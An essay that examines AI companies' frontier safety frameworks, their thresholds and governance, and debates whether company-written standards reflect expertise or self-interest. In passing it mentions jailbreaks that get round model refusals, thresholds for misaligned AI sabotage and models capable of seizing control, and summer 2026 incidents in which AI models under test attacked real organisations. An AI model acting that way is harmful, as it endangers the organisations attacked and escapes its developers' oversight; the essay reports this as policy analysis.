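# AI safety standards written by AI companies: legitimate expertise or self-interest with credibility?

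## What company safety frameworks are, and what "standard" and "capture" mean

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a company that builds advanced AI models sets out how it will test them for catastrophic dangers, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and what protections it will add if it finds any. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and at least nine other companies each have a framework. Companies began publishing them in 2023, when no law required them to, and each can amend its own.

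Governments have since drawn on these frameworks, which a handful of firms wrote as rules for judging their own products. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research institute GovAI, describes them as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. People disagree about whether to call this expertise or self-interest, and part of the disagreement is about what the words mean.

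### One threshold, taken apart

A framework is easiest to understand by following a single danger through it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, lists "critical capability levels", which are levels of dangerous ability in a model that call for stronger protections. One of them is "CBRN uplift level 1". CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using the model.

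The danger here is that people with low to medium resources could mount an attack they otherwise could not. A model reaches the level when its help to such people, in a set of reference scenarios, would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

Before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company, staff run what Google DeepMind calls early warning evaluations to find out whether the model is near that point. They also set an alert threshold, which the model should reach before it gets to the critical level. When a model reaches the threshold, the company works out how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the company judges that the level is still distant and the risk acceptable, the plan may include moving the threshold. The company reassesses later versions only if they are meaningfully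 more capable and it believes the gain could undermine its earlier case for release.

If the model does reach the level, two kinds of safeguard apply. One is security against theft, set slightly above the second level on a scale from the research organisation RAND, with extra measures such as background checks and teams that watch for insider threats. Google DeepMind says it doesn't go higher because the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it. The other kind covers how the model is used, and can include training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring accounts, verifying users and patching "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round the refusals). Staff then write a safety case, an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. They may consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker protections,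 since one more release would then add less risk.

Under Google DeepMind's framework, "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the case is good enough. The governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but names no committee or officer. The company reviews the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the text is inadequate or that it is following the framework poorly. It may then change the dangers, levels, tests or safeguards, and its corporate governance bodies review the result.

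A company safety framework is an if-then commitment: if a model reaches a given threshold, the company will have specified safeguards in place or will delay the work. Whoever writes the framework chooses which dangers count, where the threshold lies, how to measure it, who decides whether a model has met it, and how the text may change. However strict the safeguards are on paper, they take effect only if these choices allow it.

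Those choices leave a fair amount of room, judging by the other two leading frameworks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| The author's choice | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which dangers count | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, AI-driven AI research and misalignment | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research |
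| Where the threshold lies (first biological level) | Help to people of low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale | Meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| How to measure it | Early warning evaluations and alert thresholds | Automated tests with preset warning scores, then overall judgment | No tests fixed in advance; the company argues its case in a published risk report |
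| Who decides | An internal "governance function" | An internal advisory group recommends, company leaders decide, a board committee oversees | The chief executive and a designated officer; the board too, in some cases |
| How the text may change | Review at least yearly | Periodic review of the dangers; the advisory group can recommend changes | The chief executive and the officer propose, the board approves |

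The companies set similar biological thresholds but differ on other risks. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework removed persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research. Google DeepMind still has thresholds for both areas, though it calls its manipulation threshold exploratory. Anthropic's current table has no row for cyberattacks, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind both track.

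Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research differ even more clearly. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress, with AI plausibly the cause. One version of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no multiple given. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI also has a lower threshold with lighter duties. In July 2026, Anthropic revised its wording to clarify that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed level. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

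Companies have similar latitude in how they test their models and amend their rules. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because, it said, its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Around the same time, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), it found that it had finished one round of testing three days past its own three-month limit. It clarified the rule and extended the interval to six months, reasoning that rushing had made the testing worse. That is quite possibly correct, and an outside rule-maker might well have agreed to the change, but Anthropic would have had to persuade it first.

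These differences don't prove bad faith. The science of testing models for catastrophic abilities is young, and sensible people can disagree about where to draw its lines. But if three expert companies answer the same question in three ways, the evidence alone can't have determined their answers, and it is reasonable to ask what else did.

### Where the frameworks came from

The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, not from a company looking for an alternative to regulation. In September 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which proposed that a developer should state what level of AI capability its current protections could handle, and when it would have to stop until they improved. A good policy would cover five things: the limits beyond which it is unsafe to go on, the protections needed, the tests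 that give early warning, the response (including readiness to pause), and accountability to outsiders. METR hoped to win over both those who wanted a moratorium and those who thought it too early to worry. If the tests were accurate, development would stop only where danger appeared.

The proposal depended heavily on that "if", and METR acknowledged this. It warned that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch the early signs without constant false alarms. It also wrote that it expected that "voluntary commitments will be insufficient" to contain the risks, and that it did not intend such policies as a substitute for regulation. METR edited the paragraph containing those words into its present form on 26 October 2023, because readers worried that the proposal would come across as such a substitute.

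METR's proposal also had an early form of escape clause, a provision that lets a company relax its commitments, usually because a competitor has not matched them. METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while careless ones raced ahead. It therefore suggested that a developer might continue its work in some circumstances, after exhausting other remedies, including lobbying for regulation. But the developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the state authorities that its work was no longer safe.

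Anthropic's first policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before the date on METR's page. According to GovAI's analysts, its central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company loosened this promise in February 2026. OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024, the earliest date in the version history on its web page *The Frontier Safety Framework*.

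Later that month, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more have since joined them. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): the three already named, plus Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. These frameworks differ considerably. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve, and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's concerns include insecure code and discriminatory outputs, which are very different from the catastrophes the original proposal addressed.

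The frameworks also change quickly. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, as current. It is the company's ninth version in under three years and its fifth of 2026. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 dates from April 2026 and is its fourth. OpenAI has stayed with version 2, from April 2025. It was still applying that version to a new model in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, although Constantin (2026) had reported two weeks earlier, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way.

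Some companies now publish a second document, a compliance framework, to meet a legal duty. It is distinct from the company's voluntary framework, even where it borrows heavily from it. OpenAI (2026), for example, issued a "Frontier Governance Framework" in May to explain how its practices line up with legal requirements, while calling the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

### Is a framework a standard?

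In everyday speech, a standard is any yardstick people use, and the companies use the word freely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) calls the company's sets of protections "AI Safety Level Standards". OpenAI refers to security controls that meet a "High standard".

Engineers and trade lawyers use "standard" more narrowly. They usually refer to ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It defines a standard as a document, based on consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, with the aim of achieving the best degree of order in some field. The Guide defines consensus as general agreement, with no sustained opposition on matters of substance from any important part of the interests concerned, after a process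 that tries to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicts. Consensus does not require unanimity.

A company framework meets part of this definition, because it is a document containing rules and guidelines that the company uses repeatedly as new models come along. Being voluntary doesn't disqualify it, since most ISO standards are voluntary until a law or contract makes them binding. Private authorship alone doesn't disqualify it either, since ISO itself is a non-governmental organisation.

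A company framework does not meet the requirement for consensus at all. OpenAI takes feedback, where it thinks this appropriate, from academics, independent experts, the US government and an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Google DeepMind involves outside experts "as needed". This consultation may improve a framework a great deal, but the people consulted cannot block it. If a biosecurity specialist objects that the biological threshold is too high, the company can publish anyway. The framework similarly fails the requirement for approval, because it is approved by the company's own leaders or board, who represent one of the interests concerned.

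It is harder to say whether the frameworks are in "common use". The companies do borrow from each other. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that a framework from Meta helped shape its criteria for which dangers to track. METR's staff found that all twelve frameworks include protections for models in use, some form of accountability and a provision for updates. Two of the leading companies also address the rest of the industry. Google DeepMind presents its security levels as the minimum that the whole field should apply, and Anthropic's table has one column for what it plans to do itself and another for what it would recommend for everyone. These passages read like drafts of a standard, and Anthropic more or less treats them that way. It writes that the best route is probably for third parties to judge developers' safety arguments,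 with standards-setting organisations and auditors as a possible stopgap.

A framework is a company policy that can become a standard in practice if enough competitors copy it or a law relies on it. A "consensus standard" is one that several kinds of interested party have agreed on through a recognised body. The two are easy to confuse in conversation. Someone who hears that a model "meets the safety standard" may assume that a committee of regulators, scientists and consumer groups set the standard, when in fact the developer did.

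### What capture means

Capture is the steering of a rule or a rule-maker away from the public interest and towards the interest of those it governs. In the classic statement of the idea, "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires its regulation and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. The reasoning is that a favourable rule is worth a lot to a few firms, which will spend money and effort to get it, while the cost is spread across millions of people who have little reason to find out about it.

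A captured rule can therefore be strict. Stigler thought that one favour industries seek from the state is control over the entry of new rivals, and a strict rule can keep rivals out if established firms can afford to comply and newcomers can't. So critics of company-written AI rules can argue that the rules are too weak, that they are too hard on other companies, or both. The two complaints need different evidence.

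By the 2010s some scholars thought people were too quick to allege capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), reserved the term for regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. This is hard to prove, because an accuser has to give a defensible account of what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it in the industry's favour, and show that the industry intended the shift and did something that could have caused it. Showing that a rule benefits a company is not enough, since rules against counterfeit medicines benefit drug makers as well as the public. Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture, where the public would be better off with no such regulation or with a complete replacement, from weak capture, where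 the regulation still does some good but less than it should.

In the same volume, James Kwak described a subtler process, which he called cultural capture. He argued that financial regulators in the years before the 2008 crisis could come to share the industry's view without bribes or the hope of a job. People more readily accept ideas from those they consider part of their own group, those whose status they respect, and those they know socially. Cultural capture is most likely to matter where the questions are technical and the evidence is open to more than one reading, as they are with AI risk.

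A purely voluntary framework fits the Carpenter and Moss definition of capture poorly. If a company writes itself a comfortable policy, it has not redirected any public regulation, and "self-interest" is the plainer word. Capture in their sense becomes a serious possibility once a public authority starts to rely on the policy or the ideas in it.

### Three readings of the question

The complaint that authorship distorts "AI safety standards" can therefore mean at least three things, and people often slide between them.

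Capture can mean that one company's text is tilted, meaning that the five choices in its framework differ from those a competent author with nothing to sell would have made. Google DeepMind's allowance for rivals' models could have come from either kind of author. A disinterested expert could argue that holding back one more model achieves little if a dangerous ability is already on sale elsewhere with hardly any protection. A company that wanted to release its model on schedule would also want the allowance. Readers cannot tell from the wording alone which motive produced it, so the better evidence is how the company uses the allowance when a lot of money is at stake.

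Capture can also mean that the process of setting standards favors the companies, even if every text is honest. The companies have the models, the test results and many of the specialists, and they wrote the first standards, so legislators will naturally start from those. METR counted this as a benefit. Its staff hoped that the companies' practices, and the people who had carried them out, would become "immensely valuable resources" for later rules, though they added that outsiders would probably want higher safety standards than developers had set for themselves. One can check the laws to see whether outsiders got them.

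In the most far-reaching sense of capture, officials and the public have come to think of safety itself in the companies' terms. OpenAI, for example, tracks a danger most closely only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion did not meet these criteria, and OpenAI handles it under other policies. The criteria are a defensible way for one company to focus its work, but they tend to exclude harms that build up slowly or that nobody yet knows how to measure. If a minister then takes "the model is below the threshold" to mean "the model is safe", those harms are ignored even though nobody has argued that they don't matter.

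This last reading is also the hardest to prove. The idea of tying safety to capability thresholds owes much to METR, so a shared vocabulary is not by itself evidence of company influence. If the influence works through respect and familiarity, as Kwak described, there may be no intent to find, so Carpenter and Moss might not call it capture. A more practical test would be to compare the dangers officials list when they start from their own legal duties with those the companies list.

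## The case that company-written standards are legitimate expert work

Defenders of company-written frameworks argue that AI companies know things about their models that nobody else knows, and that rules written without this knowledge would be wrong or soon out of date. They add that a published company policy gives everyone else something to criticise, compare and build on. They don't usually claim that the companies are disinterested.

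Three writers have made much of this case, and all three have worked for the companies concerned. Holden Karnofsky collaborated with METR on the original proposal in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy. He is married to Anthropic's president. Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic, helped draft its first policy. Dean Ball held fellowships at several think tanks when he set out his argument in 2025, and then advised the White House on AI. By October 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Their interests don't make them wrong, but are a good reason to check whether people with other interests accept the same premises, and quite often those people do.

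### What the policies were for

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes three goals he had for the policies. One was to create pressure inside each company. A company that has publicly said a model with certain abilities is unsafe without certain protections will be embarrassed to lack them and will hurry to build them. He also wanted to test practices that lawmakers could later adopt, and to spread common knowledge of the dangers and possible remedies. He writes that neither the pressure nor the influence on law relied on the commitments being "ironclad", and that a substantial voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal.

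Karnofsky's best evidence that the pressure works concerns jailbreaks. Anthropic's policy called for models that would resist attempts to extract help with chemical and biological weapons. Engineers had to build classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide on requests for exemptions, and make sure that partners who sell the models ran the same protections. He believes that without something like the policy, only some teams would have prioritized this work, and the models' resistance would have stayed low.

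He is "pretty uncertain" whether the result justified all the effort. This is one insider's judgement, and he has no similar company without a policy to compare it with. But he is also open about what went less well, including disagreement among staff about whether the company's security target covered theft by its own skilled employees.

Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, responded to campaigners who wanted to halt AI development. He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and that a company policy could state that condition. Under his plan, companies would promise to stop at given levels of capability and resume only after meeting safety targets. Governments would then use the system as a basis for "hard regulation" of every developer.

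Hubinger thought that, with enough engineering, a company could establish what a model is able to do if it tries. Nobody yet had a reliable test of whether a model *would* try, so he wanted the policies to leave an explicit gap for models that might be capable of seizing control, to be filled later with tests based on an understanding of a model's inner workings. If the science wasn't ready in time, development would have to stop there. He also saw a tactical reason to act early, because companies give up possible future profits more readily than present ones.

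Hubinger's plan works only if companies keep the promise to stop in force until governments make it compulsory. Karnofsky's can work even if they withdraw it, and he led Anthropic's retreat from the promise partly because he thought it was distorting the company's judgement of risk. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. His version is easier to defend, but mainly because companies promise the public less under it.

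### What the companies know

The case depends most on what the companies know that outsiders don't. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists seven tasks for which only a model's developer could take primary responsibility, including checking training data for security flaws, making the model resist jailbreaks and watching for illicit use. Most of them take research and a share of the company's limited computing power. An outsider could easily write that a model must resist jailbreaks, but Anthropic's experience with its classifiers suggests why they would struggle to say how much resistance is feasible, what it would cost, or which exemptions are harmless.

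Critics of the frontier AI companies largely accept that these companies have deep technical expertise. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants enforceable federal rules, concedes this, as does a commentary in Fortune (2026) that supports independent oversight.

The advantage is only relative, though. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its models was low. Karnofsky writes that more than nine months later, after work that included a well-funded randomised trial, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Ball (2026), in *What Should Be Done*, likewise says that no one quite knows how to write an excellent safety standard, but he claims that the leading companies are "currently best positioned" to write good ones.

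The companies' advantage over governments also depends partly on political decisions, and different decisions could shrink it. In 2025 Ball acknowledged that the British and American AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, recruited able experts, and he did not list hiring among the problems peculiar to government. In June 2026 he described disarray at the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Senior officials had fired its director, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of the appointment. The remaining staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the alarm that followed Anthropic's Mythos model.

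Ball also argues that a central AI regulator would be vulnerable to capture. It would know less than the firms it oversaw and would find it hard not to defer to them. Lawyers, healthcare firms, media companies and other groups would also put pressure on it, and might lobby for rules that make competing AI products less useful. This is a fair warning that interest groups can influence public rule-makers too. But a regulator's deference is worrying because the companies' interests differ from the public's. Letting companies write the rules themselves doesn't change that, and at best makes it easier to see who wrote them.

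### Rules that go out of date

Ball thinks law should come after science and technical standards. According to the Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board he serves, he called it "backwards" in his 2024 essay "Science, Standards, Laws" to punish developers for bad outcomes before there are reasonable technical standards for a properly functioning model.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic). No research showed that catastrophic danger begins at that threshold, and the bill's supporters mostly defended it as a rough proxy for the next generation of models.

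In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to "think" before answering. It did better on many tasks the longer it did so. A smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Other frontier companies soon copied the approach.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that raising or lowering the number would not have solved the problem, because the quantity itself was becoming harder to define. Lawmakers would have had to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing power used to make artificial training data. Companies could have arranged their work to stay just under the limit.

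The example is a good argument against one kind of rule, which uses a technical property of a model to decide whether the law applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should cover large developers as organisations, and should at a minimum make them disclose important facts about their riskiest activities. They accept that a law designed this way could impose duties as heavy as those on nuclear power plants. Whether companies should write their own safety standards is a separate question, and much of the objection would not apply to an agency that could revise its rules quickly.

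Ball doubts that such an agency would get the money or the technology it needed. He cites the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. Both parties have supported the controls, but Congress has underfunded the bureau and its computer systems are out of date. In June 2026 Ball guessed that a federal safety standard issued the next day "may well become irrelevant by September". Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, also writes in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (2026) that AI laws become outdated almost immediately.

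Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* explains the same facts differently, tracing the problem to lawmakers who delegated the substance of the law to technical specifications that depend on the state of technology. American guidelines from 1978 told employers how to assess paper-and-pencil hiring tests, but neither Congress nor the federal employment regulator has produced an equivalent for machine-learning tools. As a result, the internal documents of the companies running these tools are coming to define, in practice, what anti-discrimination law requires. If this is right, companies end up writing standards partly because technology moves fast, but also because public bodies have stopped writing them.

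Company frameworks change quickly, as Anthropic's repeated revisions show. Speed is useful when a company is correcting its mistakes but less so when it is making its duties easier to meet, and readers have to examine each change to tell which has happened.

### Something to criticise, compare and build on

When a company publishes its safety policy, outsiders can criticize it, which they could not do if the company judged its models in private. In the comments below Hubinger's essay, one critic complained that existing commitments were vague and listed what a good policy would contain, including named tests, the scores that would trigger action and the safeguards that would follow. Another suggested that a company should separate what it would do alone from what it would do if its competitors agreed to do the same. Anthropic's 2026 policy makes roughly that separation in a two-column table.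 The comment may not have influenced this change, which came more than two years later.

Publication also affects a company's own staff. Karnofsky says that after Anthropic published a report on its stronger protections, staff who considered relaxing one of them often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. He thinks this discouraged changes that would have raised the risk, while leaving the company free to make changes when it needed to.

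Outsiders still see only what the companies choose to show. Ball assumes that companies may keep more detailed and candid private versions of their frameworks. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, notes that voluntary standards can offer little transparency about how they were written or whether anyone follows them.

Having several frameworks should also help people learn which ideas work. Ball makes this argument in his proposal for competing private regulators, and asks why people who value competition elsewhere assume regulation must be a monopoly. His reasoning applies to competing company policies too. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises a state law for having companies disclose their methods, because rigid technical requirements would leave less room for experiment. Karnofsky expects outside observers to compare the companies'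 published risk reports and press the weaker companies to improve, although he says the pressure will depend on how much people worry about AI.

People can learn much from such comparisons only if companies measure similar things, and their thresholds for automated AI research don't even use the same units. Catastrophic risks pose a harder problem because it is too dangerous to wait and see which framework fails. People have to learn from near misses instead, and companies usually know about those first.

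The last premise is that tested company practice gives legislators something to build on. Karnofsky hoped that if political support for AI safety proved strong, lawmakers would treat voluntary practice as a "floor" for regulation. If support proved weak, those practices might be the best anyone could get. Hubinger called voluntary commitments historically one of the most effective ways to shape regulation. He named no example but reasoned that governments are good at dealing with a reckless minority once most companies have accepted a standard.

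Events have supported about half of this. California and New York in 2025, and Illinois in 2026, passed laws that require frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Anthropic backed California's bill, SB 53, saying the bill would formalise what Anthropic and other companies already did, according to Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. Karnofsky and Hubinger had this path from company practice to law in mind. The bill required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but an official analysis for the California Assembly pointed out that it did not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures.

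Karnofsky's assessment is much the same. He writes that having a policy of this kind is a substantial part of the most promising legislation, but that lawmakers have not come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause under stated conditions. The three states adopted the idea of a framework but largely left its contents to the companies, so the laws set only a weak minimum standard.

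### Two tests of legitimacy

Even if all these premises are true, they show only that companies are useful authors. Their legitimacy depends on what gives anyone the right to make decisions for others, and political philosophers have proposed several answers.

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, distinguished two sources of legitimacy in *Governing in Europe* (1999). Decisions have "output" legitimacy if they effectively promote the welfare of the people concerned, and "input" legitimacy if they reflect what those people want. A referendum relies mainly on input legitimacy, while an independent central bank relies mainly on output legitimacy. Few voters follow the details of interest-rate policy, and the bank's claim to set rates depends on doing it well.

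The companies' record is mixed. The resistance of Anthropic's models to jailbreaks counts in their favour. The incidents of summer 2026, in which AI models under test attacked real organisations, count heavily against them. The companies had not yet released these models, so tests carried out only just before release would have come too late. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) calls the companies' development and testing procedures "dangerously inadequate" to prevent foreseeable harm.

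Paul Christiano, who founded the research organisation in which METR began, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The companies can point to particular safeguards that meet this test, but they can't yet show that their standards as a whole protect the public well. Their defenders can fairly reply that nobody knows how much worse things would have gone without these standards.

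Scharpf counted expertise as one possible source of good results for the public, but he meant independent expertise, such as that of courts and central banks. Company specialists have the relevant knowledge, but they are not independent.

The companies plainly fail on input, because the people at risk have no vote and cannot block a decision. The best answer is that elected legislators in three states looked at company frameworks and decided to require them. That provides some consent, although it covers the duty to have a framework much more clearly than the level of risk the framework allows. The consent also comes only from voters in those states, and an engineered disease would spread beyond them.

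In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked when a person should follow someone else's directions instead of acting on their own judgement. His "normal justification thesis" holds that authority is justified when following it makes people more likely to do what they already have good reason to do. A walker who wants to get down a mountain safely, for example, has reason to follow a guide who knows the route. Raz added that an authority should base its directions on its followers' reasons. A guide who takes a more dangerous path to get home sooner is no longer doing the job that justified the guide's authority.

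Company authors pass Raz's test for some people but not others. An Anthropic engineer who doesn't want to help terrorists will probably do better by working towards the company's shared target than by following a private hunch about which requests are dangerous. A small developer with no biologists may do well to use a larger company's tests. A legislator has good reason to rely on company scientists about how to measure an ability, but less reason to do so about how much of it to tolerate. Her decision should serve her constituents' interests, while a company also has to think about revenue and launch dates.

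Raz's account gives Ball some support. Raz thought an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority over drug safety, because she might do no better by following its directions than by using her own judgement. A company could make the same argument about a poorly informed federal standard. But the argument would excuse the company only where its judgement served the public's reasons as well as its own, which is the point in dispute.

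Raz's test gives companies the least support in the case of people who would suffer if a framework failed. The company decides how much danger to expose these people to, but its framework gives them no directions to follow. Raz can explain why a bystander should sometimes defer to someone who knows more than she does, but not why that person may put her in danger.

### Who may decide how much risk

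The main objection to this case is that knowing a model well helps a company estimate the chance that the model will contribute to a disaster, but doesn't give the company authority to decide how large a chance other people should have to accept. The company and those people may reasonably prefer different limits.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that if governments rely too much on industry for technical standards, private actors end up making decisions about values that belong to people who answer to the public. They call this a "democratic deficit". Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so the objection has support inside the industry. The paper also describes a "technical deficit" in government, where legislators and regulators struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough. ARI (2026) says more bluntly that if companies may define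 safety on their own terms, "there are no standards".

How far the objection applies depends on which of the author's five choices is at issue. Deciding how to measure a danger is mostly technical, so the companies' knowledge counts for a great deal. Deciding which dangers matter and where to put the threshold involves both facts and values. A biologist can estimate what a novice could do with a model's help, but has no special insight into how many deaths should make a danger worth tracking. Who applies the threshold and who may change the text are questions about power, and skill in building AI models has little to do with them. The argument from expertise therefore supports having companies write the tests and safeguards, but offers much less support for letting them control the rest.

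Defenders can reply that someone has to set thresholds before a public body is able to, because the companies already have the models. If the companies declined, they would be releasing models with no stated limit, and the public would still not be making the decision. Ball gives a version of this reply when he considers the objection that outside auditors would merely be checking a company against its own framework. He calls the criticism legitimate but says that time is short and that people have to start with the institutions they have.

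Ball's account of June 2026 also shows what can happen when a government steps in unprepared. The Trump administration had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's Fable model and appeared to be restricting OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to a few American companies. According to Ball, even the administration didn't know what a developer would have to do to satisfy it.

The reply is good, but it justifies company-written standards only as a stopgap. Companies must let better-qualified bodies take over when those are ready, and must not delay them. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) warns that non-binding rules were never meant to be permanent, and that treating them as permanent could lead to "a decade of voluntary commitments" without enforceable accountability.

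Ball is vague about when companies should stop writing the standards. He thinks that after a few years of auditing, either private bodies or a government agency might write the definitive ones, and he is neutral between them. His earlier draft law, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), was more definite. It proposed transparency duties together with a three-year "national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules. That period would have begun only if Congress passed the law. Had it begun with METR's original proposal instead, it would have ended in September 2026.

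The reply is already becoming less convincing on how much risk the public should bear. Legislators don't need to know how to test a model to say what chance of mass casualties they will accept, or to make developers justify their own figure to someone outside the company. Three states have passed laws on frontier AI and could have used them to do this. Karnofsky himself agrees that "We can't leave this up to the companies".

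On tests and safeguards, the reply should hold for longer, probably for some years, until people outside the companies have the staff, computing power and model access that the work requires. Governments can pay for the staff and computers. But unless a law compels them to grant access, the companies decide who gets it, so they have some control over how long they remain the only people qualified to write the tests.

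## The case that authorship lends credibility to self-interested choices

Critics can accept that AI companies know their own models best and still object to letting them write the standards. They argue that setting a capability threshold involves a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Facts alone can't settle that judgement, because it depends partly on how bad one thinks different mistakes would be, and the company making it gains from being lenient. The company then publishes its judgement among levels, evaluations and "standards", which makes it look like an engineering result. Readers end up trusting it more than they would if the company simply announced how much danger it had decided they should live with.

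Authorship could lend credibility to self-interested choices without anyone lying. This makes the argument harder to dismiss than an accusation of bad faith, but also harder to prove. The evidence for its early steps is much better than the evidence for the last step.

### The judgement inside a threshold

Suppose a company decides that a model needs stronger protections once it gives novices "meaningful" help with a biological weapon. The company has also decided that it can tolerate the risk from a model that gives slightly less help, whether or not anyone has quantified it.

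In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which state how much risk would be too much. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They therefore advise companies to set a risk threshold first, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They also argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to say how much risk is too much.

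British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). An international panel of experts found in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that AI companies' frameworks typically contain no explicit figure of this kind. Part of the reason, according to an update to the panel's previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), is that the field lacks clear methods for defining acceptable risk or for linking a model's capabilities to it.

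Defenders can fairly say that the numbers are missing because the science is young. A company that wrote "one in a million" today would be making the figure up, and the figure might mislead people more than a verbal threshold does. But a company that leaves out the number is still making a judgement, and outsiders will find that judgement harder to identify and dispute.

More expertise wouldn't remove it either, for a reason Richard Rudner gave in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand more evidence than someone checking belt buckles for defects. Philosophers call the chance of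 such a mistake "inductive risk".

An AI company usually tests the hypothesis that a new model is below the threshold for danger. If the company wrongly accepts that hypothesis, it sells a dangerous model, and if it wrongly rejects it, customers wait for a harmless one. Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, points out that institutions have good reasons to weigh such errors differently. Emergency rooms tolerate many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

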